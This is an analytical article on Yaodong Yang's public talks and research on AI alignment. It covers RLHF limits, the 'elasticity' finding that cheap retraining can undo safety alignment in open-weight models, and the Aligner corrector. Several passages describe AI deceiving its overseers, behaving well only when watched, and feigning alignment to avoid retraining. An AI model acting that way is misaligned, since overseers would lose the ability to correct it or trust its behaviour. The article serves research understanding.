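# Yaodong Yang's public talks and interviews on AI risk and alignment

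## Who Yaodong Yang is and how Yang describes the risks of AI

Yaodong Yang (杨耀东) is a computer scientist at Peking University who works on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system act in line with human intentions and values. Yang is a Boya Assistant Professor at the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, deputy director of its Centre for AI Safety and Governance, and head of the PKU Alignment and Interaction Research Lab (PAIR Lab). The Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*, a profile from Yang's 2024–2025 fellowship there, also lists Yang as chief scientist for language-model safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute. Yang's research covers reinforcement learning (programs that learn from rewards), multi-agent learning (several programs that learn alongside one another), robotics and alignment. Yang earned a doctorate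 at University College London and worked at the insurer AIG, Huawei UK and King's College London before moving to Peking University. Yang also led the alignment of the language models Baichuan2, Pengcheng Naohai 33B and Hong Kong's HKGAI.

### How a language model gets its behaviour

A large language model learns in two stages. In pretraining, by far the larger stage, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing. The resulting model can continue a chemistry lecture or a racist rant about equally well, because the collection contains both. Post-training then turns this text predictor into something that follows instructions and behaves acceptably. Developers usually start post-training with example answers for the model to imitate, then move on to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

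RLHF starts with people comparing two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. They model the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores give a 50% chance and a two-point lead gives about 88%. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. They subtract a penalty that grows as the model's outputs drift away from those it gave before this step, because the reward model is only reliable on answers fairly similar to the ones people rated.

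Much of Yang's scepticism about RLHF comes from the fact that the score is a stand-in for human values, made from a finite number of human choices. Another problem is that the model's good behaviour is stored in the same parameters, or weights, as everything else it has learned. When a developer publishes those parameters (open weights), anyone can download the model, run it and retrain it, and the retraining may undo the alignment. Yang's group has a theory, which it calls elasticity, of why alignment is easy to undo.

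### What Yang has said, and where

Little of the public record consists of Yang's own spoken words. Most of it is an abstract, a one-line summary and a set of slides:

- In December 2023 Yang took part in the Singapore Conference on AI. The participant page, SCAI's *Yaodong YANG* (2023), has a biography and no remarks.
- On 5 July 2024 Yang joined a roundtable with Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The host was Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety.
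- On 22 November 2024 Yang gave an hour-long evening talk at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST).
- By January 2025 a long Chinese slide deck by Yang, "人工智能对齐方法与思考" ("AI alignment: methods and reflections"), was online.

The deck belongs to the *Evolutionary Vision+x Oriented Learning (EVOL) Seminar Series*, which began in 2024 and mostly hosts computer vision talks for researchers and students at China Telecom's AI arm and Northwestern Polytechnical University. The published schedule runs from 12 April to 2 August 2024 and does not include Yang, so the talk probably took place between August 2024 and January 2025, unless the schedule is incomplete. There is no known talk by Yang at BAAI's annual conference, and no known interview with Yang in the Chinese media. Concordia AI co-hosted a full day on safety and alignment at the 2023 conference, with speakers from Peking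 University and elsewhere, but *AI Safety in China #1*, Concordia AI's publication, does not include Yang in its highlights.

At the Shanghai roundtable, Yang stressed worries about AI systems that replicate and improve themselves without human involvement, according to a one-sentence account in Concordia AI's summary (2024). The panel agreed that existing alignment techniques could not ensure that models are safe. The abstract for Yang's Hong Kong talk, HKUST's *Safe and Value Alignment Towards Large AI Models* (2024), is more academic in tone. In it, Yang asks whether language models can truly be aligned, whether RLHF reliably converges, and whether alignment makes a model safer at all, then promises to look at methods beyond RLHF, such as training for several objectives at once. The abstract doesn't mention extinction or rivalry between states, both of which appear in the deck.

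### The risks in the slide deck

Yang's slides include Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the fictional rules under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them, and may protect itself only when that conflicts with neither duty. They also include a question that the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised in 1960, which asks how sure we are that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want, if we cannot easily interrupt its operation. Wiener's question has held up better than Asimov's laws, which assume that somebody can define "harm" in a form a machine can apply. RLHF avoids the need for such a definition by learning from human choices, but it still faces Wiener's problem because the purpose it gives the machine is to get a high score from the reward model.

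The deck also includes a well-known sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published it in May 2023 with hundreds of signatures. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese-language survey of the field by Yang and three co-authors, repeats the sentence in its abstract to explain why alignment matters. The sentence shows that many specialists take the possibility of extinction seriously, but it gives no mechanism or probability, so any persuasive case the deck makes for this risk must come from the more specific dangers that Yang lists.

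One of those is deception of overseers. In RLHF, if a model produces a wrong answer that looks right to the rater, the rater prefers it, the reward model learns to score such answers highly, and the next round of training produces more of them. This can happen without any malice or planning. The more alarming version, in which a system behaves well because it is under observation, also assumes that the system can tell when people are watching and has aims that differ from theirs. It would be far harder to catch, since people usually check a model by looking at how it behaves in tests.

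Yang's other specific claim is that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. The claim reflects Yang's background in multi-agent learning, and I think it is the most distinctive idea in the deck.

Two fishing companies might each have an AI agent that manages its fleet. If both agents hold back, each company earns 3. If both overfish, each earns 2. If only one overfishes, its company earns 4 and the other earns 1. Each company earns more if its agent overfishes, whatever the other agent does, so two obedient and honest agents will both overfish, and each company will earn 2 when it could have earned 3. Calling an agent that empties the sea unsafe makes safety depend partly on what happens when agents meet, which nobody can establish by testing one agent alone. This is close to what Yang wanted to show. The argument proves that such failures can happen but doesn't show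 how often they will, so it is weaker as a forecast. Qiao Yu of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed institute, shares Yang's interest in multi-agent alignment and presented research on it at the Shanghai forum.

### Does nuclear power spend 90% on safety?

To show how neglected the problem is, Yang claims in the deck that 90% of nuclear power's costs go to safety, while the AI industry spends almost nothing on it.

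The 90% figure for safety's share of nuclear costs has no traceable source and would be hard to measure. Accounts of nuclear costs usually divide the money into construction, financing, fuel, operation and decommissioning. A containment dome is plainly a safety cost, but a reactor vessel serves both safety and power generation. If the figure were literally true, the turbines, generators, fuel and much of the loan interest would together make up no more than 10% of the total. The figure is more defensible as a loose way of saying that safety requirements shape nearly every part of a nuclear plant and account for much of its expense, which is a reasonable point about a mature and dangerous industry.

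"Almost nothing" is more accurate, though it too depends on what one counts. RLHF makes a model more useful as well as safer, and a company that counted all of it as safety work would report a respectable share. Chinese experts' proposals at the Shanghai forum indirectly suggest that the actual share is below 10%. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now leads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, asked for 10% of AI research and development to go to safety, and the legal scholar Ji Weidong supported one third.

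Some AI safety work does take place in China. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had a dedicated safety team for large models by 2024, and researchers at Alibaba and Beijing Jiaotong University had tested ten models for safety in 2023. Peking University's *LLM Safety Alignment Center* describes a centre built on the work of Yang's team. But much of this work is done at universities and state-backed institutes, and these examples don't show how many people work on safety at the companies that build the leading models. Chinese developers do not routinely publish safety headcounts or budgets, so the claim remains untested for 2026.

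Engineers can calculate how a reactor will fail and spend money on preventing it, which further limits the comparison with AI. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, said in Yicai Global's July 2025 article *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* that AI safety lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. A bigger budget alone would not provide those guarantees. Yang proposes what the deck calls verifiable value safety, a checkable guarantee that a system's conduct respects human values.

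### An atomic bomb or a public good

Yang gives two quite different reasons for wanting that guarantee. One is that the United States and China are in a contest, which Yang likens to the race for the atomic bomb, and verifiable safety will decide who wins. The other is that AI safety is a global public good.

The bomb comparison is in tension with the idea of safety methods as a public good. A laboratory that took the comparison seriously would have reason to keep its best method secret, because a bomb is most valuable to a country that alone has it. A public good, in the economist's sense, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to stop anyone from using. Safety methods also become more valuable as more developers adopt them, so a laboratory that saw them as a public good would publish. A country could hold both views if it sought influence by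 developing a method first and then giving it away, or if it used the method to deploy powerful systems sooner because it could trust them. Either strategy would be coherent, but the language of a race does not favour giving the method away.

Some of the slides read like a funding proposal, which may explain the mixture. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, Chinese leaders have signalled concern about AI safety, but their immediate priority has been innovation for economic growth. Anyone seeking funding in that setting has good reason to present safety as a way to win. Readers therefore have some reason to discount the grander strategic claims and the nuclear percentage. They have less reason to discount the argument about groups of agents, because its merits don't depend on who funds the work.

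### The Beijing and Venice statements

The public-good language in the deck likely comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started in 2023. Yang signed the Beijing and Venice statements, according to the list of signatories on *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

The Beijing meeting took place on 10 and 11 March 2024, with BAAI as a partner. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) gives its purpose as preventing catastrophic and existential risks. The signatories drew five red lines. No AI system should:

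- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood to cross any of the other lines

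They also called on developers and government funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety. This is the only spending target Yang has publicly endorsed, and it is more useful than the nuclear figure because a developer could be held to it.

The first and last red lines match what Yang stressed in Shanghai four months later and the slides' material on deception. The signature therefore probably reflects Yang's own priorities, although a joint statement is always a compromise and signing it doesn't show that Yang helped write it.

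In Venice that September, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), the scientists called AI safety a "global public good" and urged governments and researchers to cooperate. They asked for international emergency preparations, for developers to make a strong safety case before deploying the most capable models, and for research into ways of verifying safety claims, including those of other countries. The last request is close to Yang's interest in checkable guarantees, and its purpose is to let rivals trust each other. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the meetings to the scientists' conferences that helped bring about the nuclear arms treaties and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The atomic age therefore offers a precedent for each of Yang's framings, and the Venice statement follows the precedent of the treaties.

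The series has since focused more on misuse. At its fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, participants warned that groups with limited technical skill could master some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year, as Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reports. Yang has emphasized what AI systems might do themselves rather than how people might misuse them.

### Other Chinese scientists

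Other Chinese AI researchers have voiced worries similar to Yang's. Huang Tiejun of BAAI, who also signed the Beijing statement, said in 2023 that it would be hard to control something more intelligent than people. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that year that AI carries a risk of human extinction, but doubted that today's generative models are really intelligent. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also warns of losing control, but proposes a "45-degree law" under which capability and safety advance at roughly the same rate. This allows fast development and assumes that safety can keep up.

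Others emphasize different concerns. On Yang's panel, Shao Jing, who heads that laboratory's large-model safety team, expected the risks to intensify in particular domains such as scientific research. Zhang Linghan, a law professor, separated immediate risks from uncertain future ones and argued that China, as a "leading follower", needs rules that foster the technology while settling who is legally responsible for it. Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, saw a contradiction between developing AI and governing it, and said that geopolitical competition makes this contradiction worse. On that view, the competition in Yang's slides is part of the danger and a poor argument for funding work to reduce it.

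## The elasticity argument that language models resist alignment

The abstract for Yang's HKUST talk leaves open whether anyone can truly align a language model, and it doesn't mention elasticity. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), with Yang as last author, give the fullest answer in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that post-training changes a model only superficially, and that a little further training can return it to the behaviour it learned in pretraining.

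The paper divides elasticity into two effects. Resistance means that a pretrained model is harder to align than to return to its original state. Rebound means that the more thoroughly a developer has aligned a model, the faster it reverts when someone trains it in the opposite direction. The paper calls a reversal "inverse alignment" if it uses far less data than the alignment did and leaves the model within a chosen small distance of the original. Without the condition on data, the idea would be trivial, since anyone who can train a model one way can train it another way with enough examples.

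The models in the paper's experiments did behave better at first, so the paper doesn't show that alignment is impossible. It is about how well alignment survives retraining.

### The spring

Hooke's law, F = −kx, gives the force F with which a spring of stiffness k pulls back when it is stretched a distance x from its resting length. In the analogy, the resting length is the behaviour a model learned in pretraining, and x is the change that alignment made to that behaviour. The stiffness k stands for properties of the model, such as its size and how much text it learned from, and F is the pull back towards pretrained behaviour.

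x is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. For probabilities P and Q, it is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all outputs, and it is zero when P and Q are identical. If a pretrained model refuses a dangerous request half the time and the aligned version refuses it 90% of the time, the divergence of the aligned model from the pretrained one is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits.

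If models behave like springs, heavily aligned ones should revert faster, because a spring pulls harder the further it is stretched. The reversal should also start quickly and then level off, because the pull weakens as the spring shortens.

The paper's version of the analogy uses two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, so stiffness times stretch is equal for the two, and the softer spring stretches more. Ji and colleagues treat dataset size as stiffness. The vast pretraining set is the stiff spring and the small alignment set is the soft one, so when further training pulls on both, alignment weakens first.

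The spring is only an analogy. A stretched spring moves as soon as someone lets go, but an aligned model that nobody retrains stays the same because its weights don't change. The "force" describes how a model responds to more training, and the paper doesn't measure a stiffness that would predict how far a given model will revert. KL divergence also differs from a length because it depends on which model comes first. Swapping the two models in the example gives 0.74 bits.

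In a short talk, *Deceptive Alignment & Thinking Monitor in LLMs*, Jiaming Ji (2025), the paper's first-named author, also used the spring analogy to explain deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to be aligned to avoid retraining or to win trust. The analogy isn't enough to support that explanation. Elasticity concerns what happens when somebody changes a model's weights, whereas a deceptive model would act differently under observation with the same weights, so a model could be very elastic without deceiving anyone.

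### Language models as compressors

The theory behind the spring analogy treats a language model as a program for compressing text. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a word to which the model gives probability p. A word with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Training lowers the average number of bits per word, so learning to predict text and learning to compress it are the same task.

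Ji and colleagues build a simplified model of this process. They turn every text into a string of 0s and 1s and arrange the strings as a tree, with each branch labeled with the share of the dataset that follows it. Because real models have limited capacity, the researchers keep only the top layers of the tree, and keep more layers for a bigger model. They then compress the pruned tree with Huffman coding, a standard method that gives the most common strings the shortest codes. When a model learns from several datasets, they merge the trees and weight each one by its dataset's size.

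That weighting favours the larger dataset. Suppose the pretraining set holds 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the alignment set holds 1 billion. A change that saves a thousandth of a bit per token on the pretraining set saves 1 billion bits in total. If the same change adds half a bit per token on the alignment set, it adds 500 million bits there. The net saving is 500 million bits, although the compressor now handles the alignment data much worse. Yang and his co-authors compare this to a region with one metropolis and some villages, where planners who want the most economic output send resources to the metropolis first.

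The theorem adds a third and still smaller dataset, which represents later fine-tuning, and describes how the compression of the other two changes as it grows. If R is the size of the pretraining set divided by the size of the alignment set, then:

change for alignment data ≈ constant × R × change for pretraining data

If R is 1,000 and the constant is 1, fine-tuning that changes the number of bits needed to encode each token of pretraining data by 0.0001 changes the number for alignment data by 0.1. Multiplying each change by the relative size of its dataset gives the same product (1,000 × 0.0001 = 1 × 0.1), just as the rule for the two springs requires.

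The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The model trains on all three datasets together.
- The contents of the datasets are independent of one another.
- The pretraining set is much larger than the alignment set, which is much larger than the fine-tuning set.
- In every dataset, the frequencies of different texts follow the same Pareto distribution, a pattern in which a few texts are very common and most are rare.

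Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the main limitation of their theory. Their assumption of joint training is more troubling, because developers train on the pretraining and alignment sets one after another. Suppose 10% of the relevant passages in the pretraining set contain a refusal, and all of those in the alignment set do. A model that learned from both at once, at a pretraining-to-alignment ratio of 1,000 to 1, would refuse (1,000 × 10% + 1 × 100%)/1,001 of the time, or about 10.1%, so alignment would have almost no effect. In practice it has a large effect, partly because it comes last, and the theorem doesn't account for the order of training.

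The theorem as printed also seems to contain an error. In it, compression gets worse for both datasets at once. But if a compressor is already the best possible for the two datasets combined, a tiny change leaves the combined total the same, to a first approximation. If the alignment data takes more bits, the pretraining data must take fewer. The 1,000-to-1 ratio between the two changes still holds after this correction, even without the Pareto assumption, but the changes go in opposite directions. Which dataset is compressed less well then depends on the new data. Fine-tuning on text that resembles the pretraining set would weaken alignment, but the theorem doesn't establish that fine-tuning in general will do so.

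### The experiments

Because the theory is this uncertain, the argument depends mostly on the experiments. Ji and colleagues tested resistance on three of Meta's open models (Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 billion). They trained each on a dataset for helpfulness (Alpaca), one for honesty (TruthfulQA) and one for harmlessness (BeaverTails), and saved a copy after each third of the data. Each copy then answered new prompts. Forward alignment meant training an earlier copy on a later copy's answers, and inverse alignment meant training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers. A lower training loss means the model fits the answers more easily.

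These are the losses between the first and third copies, with inverse alignment before the slash and forward alignment after it:

| Quality | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.167 / 0.235 | 0.184 / 0.235 | 0.234 / 0.259 |
| Honesty | 0.201 / 0.254 | 0.183 / 0.243 | 0.239 / 0.290 |
| Harmlessness | 0.285 / 0.288 | 0.246 / 0.261 | 0.228 / 0.271 |

Inverse alignment had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, including those between neighbouring copies. The gap ranged from about 30% in one helpfulness comparison to 0.1% in one honesty comparison, and for harmlessness on the two Llama 2 models it stayed below 6%. The paper gives a single figure for each loss and no measure of variation between runs, so the smallest gaps mean little individually. The consistency is more persuasive, but it may have another explanation, because the two directions use different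 answers as training data. If the earlier copies wrote more predictable text, training on it would give a lower loss anyway.

To test for rebound, the group trained Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 2B to continue film reviews in a positive tone or to answer questions safely. They used 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, then 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite behaviour. Separate scoring models rated the results for sentiment or safety. When models had been trained on more good examples, their scores started higher, fell faster and ended lower. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, as the spring analogy predicts.

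The effect grew with model size and with the amount of pretraining data. Among versions of Alibaba's Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' performance fell faster at first and more slowly later. The same pattern strengthened across snapshots of TinyLlama, a small open model, taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. In tests that used only film reviews, the group also found elasticity in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and in TinyLlama snapshots from 0.1 trillion tokens onwards.

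The models were also elastic when the group trained them on bad examples first and good examples second. The resistance described in the paper's title therefore applies to any small amount of later training, not only to alignment, so a model that someone has lightly trained to misbehave should also be fairly easy to correct.

### Is this more than forgetting?

Neural networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This would also explain why models lose their alignment. Elasticity is the stronger claim that a model moves back towards its pretrained behaviour in particular, and does so faster if it was more aligned.

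The rebound experiments only partly separate the two explanations. Their training data showed the opposite of the aligned behaviour, which would push a model in that direction whether or not it was elastic. The faster fall also has a simpler explanation. A model that has learned from 10,000 safe answers gives unsafe answers a very low probability, so each unsafe example causes a larger correction. This doesn't easily explain why the most aligned models ended up with the worst scores. Larger corrections should let their scores fall to the level of the other models' scores, but not below it. Their lower final scores are the paper's best evidence that rebound is a distinct effect.

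A cleaner test would be to retrain aligned models on neutral data and check whether they move towards their pretrained behaviour or just drift. Ji and colleagues cite earlier findings that harmless data can weaken safeguards. This is closer to the case in the theorem, but ordinary forgetting would also have this effect. The results on model size are ambiguous too, because larger models tend to learn more from a few examples of anything, and Ji and colleagues found that they responded more strongly to both good and bad examples.

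It is also unclear how far the results apply to the most capable systems. Most of the models were small, and the one large model was tested only on film reviews. The initial alignment came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. The group used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, only for the reversal. Commercial developers usually add reinforcement learning and use far more data. In the spring analogy, more alignment data makes the soft spring stiffer but also stretches it further, and the theory doesn't establish which effect would be larger. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that cost kept them from tracking elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment.

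### Later work

Ji and colleagues won a Best Paper award for this work at ACL 2025, the leading conference on computational linguistics. Later research has qualified the idea and built on it.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests whether a model that has reverted to its earlier behaviour has fully returned to its original state. The experiment fine-tunes a model in one direction, then reverses the training until its behaviour score matches the original model's. If the reversal were complete, the model would give the first round's training data the same probability as the original did. Instead, the reverted models kept differences that reflected their training history, and those with more exposure in the first round relearned the behaviour faster. The paper calls these results compatible with elasticity, but concludes that a pull towards pretraining can't explain them on its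 own.

The finding shows another limit of the analogy, since a spring at its resting length is the same however far it was stretched. It also weakens the evidence for inverse alignment in the strict sense, because the rebound experiments measured sentiment and safety scores, and a model can match its old score and still differ from the original model. The faster relearning is mildly encouraging because it suggests that repairing a model's alignment could take less work than creating it did.

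*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) accepts the elasticity framework and examines which training examples do the most damage. It links reversion to "high-gradient" examples, where the aligned model's predictions are furthest from what the example teaches, and uses this link to select data for fine-tuning. Because the paper assumes elasticity, it is weak evidence for the theory. The link between reversion and large corrections fits the simpler explanation of rebound just as well.

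### What Yang concludes

Yang infers that pretraining should prepare a model for alignment. If a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, developers can improve what it learns there. Ji and colleagues write that cleaning the pretraining data makes a model easier to shape later, although they don't consider the cleaning cost-effective.

The reasoning doesn't depend on the theorem, because a model can't return to something it never learned. Removing documents from the training data is more promising for narrow knowledge than for general character. A developer can remove documents about making a particular poison, but deceit and cruelty appear throughout novels, history and the news, and a model trained without any examples of them would be bad at recognizing them. Someone who had the missing documents could still train the model on them, although that should take more data and effort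 than reviving something the model has already learned.

Yang also concludes that evaluations should measure how easily alignment can be undone. An ordinary safety test scores a model as it stands, so two models can get the same score even if one would lose its safeguards after a tenth as much retraining. Evaluators could instead retrain copies of each model within a fixed budget and record how quickly the score falls, and then how quickly it recovers. This would be worth doing even if elasticity turned out to be ordinary forgetting, because people relying on a safeguard need to know how much retraining it can withstand.

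## Whether alignment can keep pace with capability

Yang doubts that today's alignment methods will work on much more capable models, even if nobody tries to undo them. In the slide deck, Yang calls RLHF hard, slow and expensive, and argues that people have conflicting preferences and can't reliably judge systems smarter than themselves. Yang sees hope in using a small model to improve a larger one, which may work because correcting an answer is easier than producing one. In the long run, Yang wants a guarantee of safety that anyone can check.

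### The cost and difficulty of judging answers

RLHF needs many human judgements, and good ones take longer as the tasks get harder. Suppose a developer wants 50,000 comparisons and each takes five minutes. That is about 4,200 hours of work. If raters have to read a book before comparing summaries of it, and each comparison takes eight hours, the total is 400,000 hours, or about 200 years for one full-time worker. A rater who skips the reading can only judge how convincing a summary sounds.

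In their Chinese survey of the field, Ji and colleagues also give cost and complexity as the main obstacles to human oversight, and describe several ways AI could help. Another model can rate the answers, people can split a task into parts small enough to check, or two models can debate in front of a human judge. Debate relies on the assumption that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, and Ji and colleagues warn that some questions may be too complex for the judge to follow. These methods greatly reduce the cost of oversight but do less to solve the problem of judgement, because a developer who relies on an AI rater still needs a reason to trust it.

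Based on this worry, the deck forecasts that RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO) will stop being suitable for models above 100 billion parameters. The forecast was doubtful from the start because Meta had already used DPO in July 2024 on Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. DeepSeek also trained R1, a 671-billion-parameter model released in January 2025, partly with reward models for human preferences.

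Yang was closer to the truth about the general direction. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in July 2025, on tasks with checkable answers and on the model's own ratings of its work. Reinforcement learning has since driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), an article about tests by the American non-profit METR. Human preferences are now one source of feedback among several. But the number of parameters was a poor predictor of this change, and the companies with the strongest models of 2026 don't publish their parameter counts, so outsiders can't check the threshold against those models.

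### Burger, sushi and pasta

The deck illustrates conflicting preferences with the example of someone who prefers a burger to sushi, sushi to pasta, and pasta to the burger. A reward model gives each dish a single score r, so it cannot represent these preferences, however much data it is trained on. It would need r(burger) > r(sushi) > r(pasta) > r(burger), which would make the burger's score higher than itself.

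A group can have circular preferences even if every member is consistent. Suppose three friends rank the dishes like this:

- Ann: burger, sushi, pasta
- Bo: sushi, pasta, burger
- Cai: pasta, burger, sushi

Two of the three prefer the burger to sushi, two prefer sushi to pasta, and two prefer pasta to the burger. In the formula that reward models use, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a lead of about 0.69 points. If the burger leads sushi by 0.69 and sushi leads pasta by 0.69, the burger must lead pasta by 1.39, so the model predicts that 80% of people will choose the burger over pasta. Only a third do. The best fit to all three votes gives every dish the same score, which predicts an even split each time and loses the two-to-one majorities.

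A developer could instead train a model to predict the winner of each pair without assigning scores. The safest choice is then to serve each dish a third of the time, because no single dish can win more than half the votes against that mixture. Choosing at random is fine for dinner but unsuitable for advising someone on whether to have an operation. Training for several objectives at once, which Yang proposed in Hong Kong, would treat helpfulness and safety as separate objectives, but somebody would still have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

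The example proves that a single score can't represent every pattern of preferences, but it doesn't show how often real ratings form circles. A simpler conflict, in which some people want blunt answers and others want cautious ones, is probably more common. A single score handles that badly too, but a developer can often solve it by letting users choose.

### Aligner: a small model that corrects a large one

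*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a paper with Yang as last author, leaves a large language model unchanged and adds a small model that reads the question and the large model's answer, then writes a better answer. The idea is that the small model can improve an answer it couldn't have written itself, as an editor can improve a novel without being able to write one.

To train the small model, they gathered about 27,000 questions and generated answers with open models. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators then revised the answers to follow written principles, leaving those that already did unchanged. They first trained Aligner to copy answers, then to produce the revised versions. Aligner doesn't need the large model's parameters, so one trained copy can correct many models, including those that companies offer only as an online service.

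Training therefore takes fewer resources. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the paper estimates that RLHF takes 22.5 times the training resources of a 7-billion-parameter Aligner, and DPO takes 11.25 times. But every answer must pass through a second model, which makes the system slower and more expensive to run. *Stream Aligner* (2025), a follow-up, corrects one sentence at a time, copying good sentences and rewriting bad ones.

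The group tested three sizes of Aligner on 11 models. These are the average gains on two sets of safety-related questions, compared with the original answers:

| Aligner size | Helpfulness, all models | Harmlessness, all models | Helpfulness, GPT-4 | Harmlessness, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 17.9% | 21.6% | 10.3% | 28.9% |
| 7 billion | 21.9% | 23.8% | 17.5% | 26.9% |
| 13 billion | 20.2% | 26.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |

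The abstract gives a 68.9% gain in helpfulness for the 7-billion-parameter version of Aligner, more than three times the 21.9% in the body of the paper. The higher figure matches the average of the empathy and reasoning tests, and the lower one matches the tests labelled "helpful" in the paper. Yang says in his slide deck that Aligner made GPT-4 21.5% safer, but that figure is roughly the smallest version's average across all 11 models. The smallest version's gain on GPT-4 was higher, at about 29%. All three versions slightly lowered GPT-4's score for reliability, so Aligner didn't make it more truthful.

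The results show that a small model can improve a larger one's answers. They are weaker evidence for weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor improves a stronger model, because GPT-4 helped write the corrections that Aligner was trained on. When Aligner improves GPT-4's answers, some of the improvement may therefore come from GPT-4 itself. A stricter test would use only corrections from people or models that are worse at the task than the model being corrected. Aligner also does not address elasticity, since anyone who has the large model's weights can run that model without Aligner.

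Yang also claims that gains in capability can improve safety. If so, a more capable corrector model, such as a larger version of Aligner, should make answers safer. The average gain in harmlessness did rise from 21.6% to 26.0% with larger versions of Aligner, but for GPT-4's answers it fell from 28.9% to 22.6%, while the gain in helpfulness nearly tripled. A more capable corrector therefore doesn't always improve safety more, at least with these models, which are now several generations old.

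METR's recent tests suggest another limit. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Correcting an answer is much easier than producing one when mistakes are easy to recognize, as when a program crashes. Yang most needs good correctors for questions about values, where mistakes are rarely that obvious.

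### Verifiable value safety

Yang proposes verifiable value safety as the goal, with a structure borrowed from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The structure has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a safety specification that states what must not happen, and a verifier that checks that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right. In the deck, Yang also proposes limiting capability growth to what safety can support.

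An AI-controlled drug pump shows how such a guarantee could work. Suppose the world model assumes that a patient's body clears at least 10% of a drug every hour, and the specification allows no more than 50 milligrams in the body. A limiter on the pump lets the AI add at most 5 milligrams an hour. If the patient has 50 milligrams now, at most 45 will remain after an hour, and the pump can then raise the total to no more than 50. The same reasoning applies to every later hour. The proof holds whatever the AI decides, so nobody has to understand how it makes its decisions.

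But if the patient's kidneys are failing and the body clears only 5% an hour, the drug can build up towards 100 milligrams, even though the proof is still valid for the patient in the world model. The "100%" value safety in Yang's deck can't be achieved, mainly because a proof that a system is safe in a model of the world can't show that the model matches the world. Values add a further difficulty, because a verifier can only check what somebody has managed to write down, and "respects the patient's dignity" doesn't have an exact meaning as "50 milligrams" does.

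Advocates of guaranteed safe AI have a good reply to part of this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows a guarantee to be an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification, and it doesn't require a complete world model. The model needs only enough detail for the task, and should allow for more possible outcomes where it is uncertain. The pump's designers could assume that the body clears just 2% an hour and cut the maximum dose to 1 milligram. The limit of 50 would then hold for far more patients, although some might get too little medicine.

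The reply makes the goal more realistic by giving up certainty, but even small risks add up over many actions. If each action independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, a million actions have a 63% chance of causing at least one. The reply also works best for narrow systems. A general assistant can affect almost any part of life, so its world model would have to cover almost all of it. Yang's scheme is therefore more promising for pumps and power grids than for the broad human values in its name.

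### Fifteen years

The deck gives this programme a fifteen-year horizon, to about 2040, with staged targets. Capability is growing on a much shorter timescale. METR measures it by how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this task length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year, on tasks that mostly involve software. If the trend continued, task length would grow a thousandfold during a single three-year stage of Yang's plan. The trend may well not continue, but the plan would be in trouble even at a fraction of that rate.

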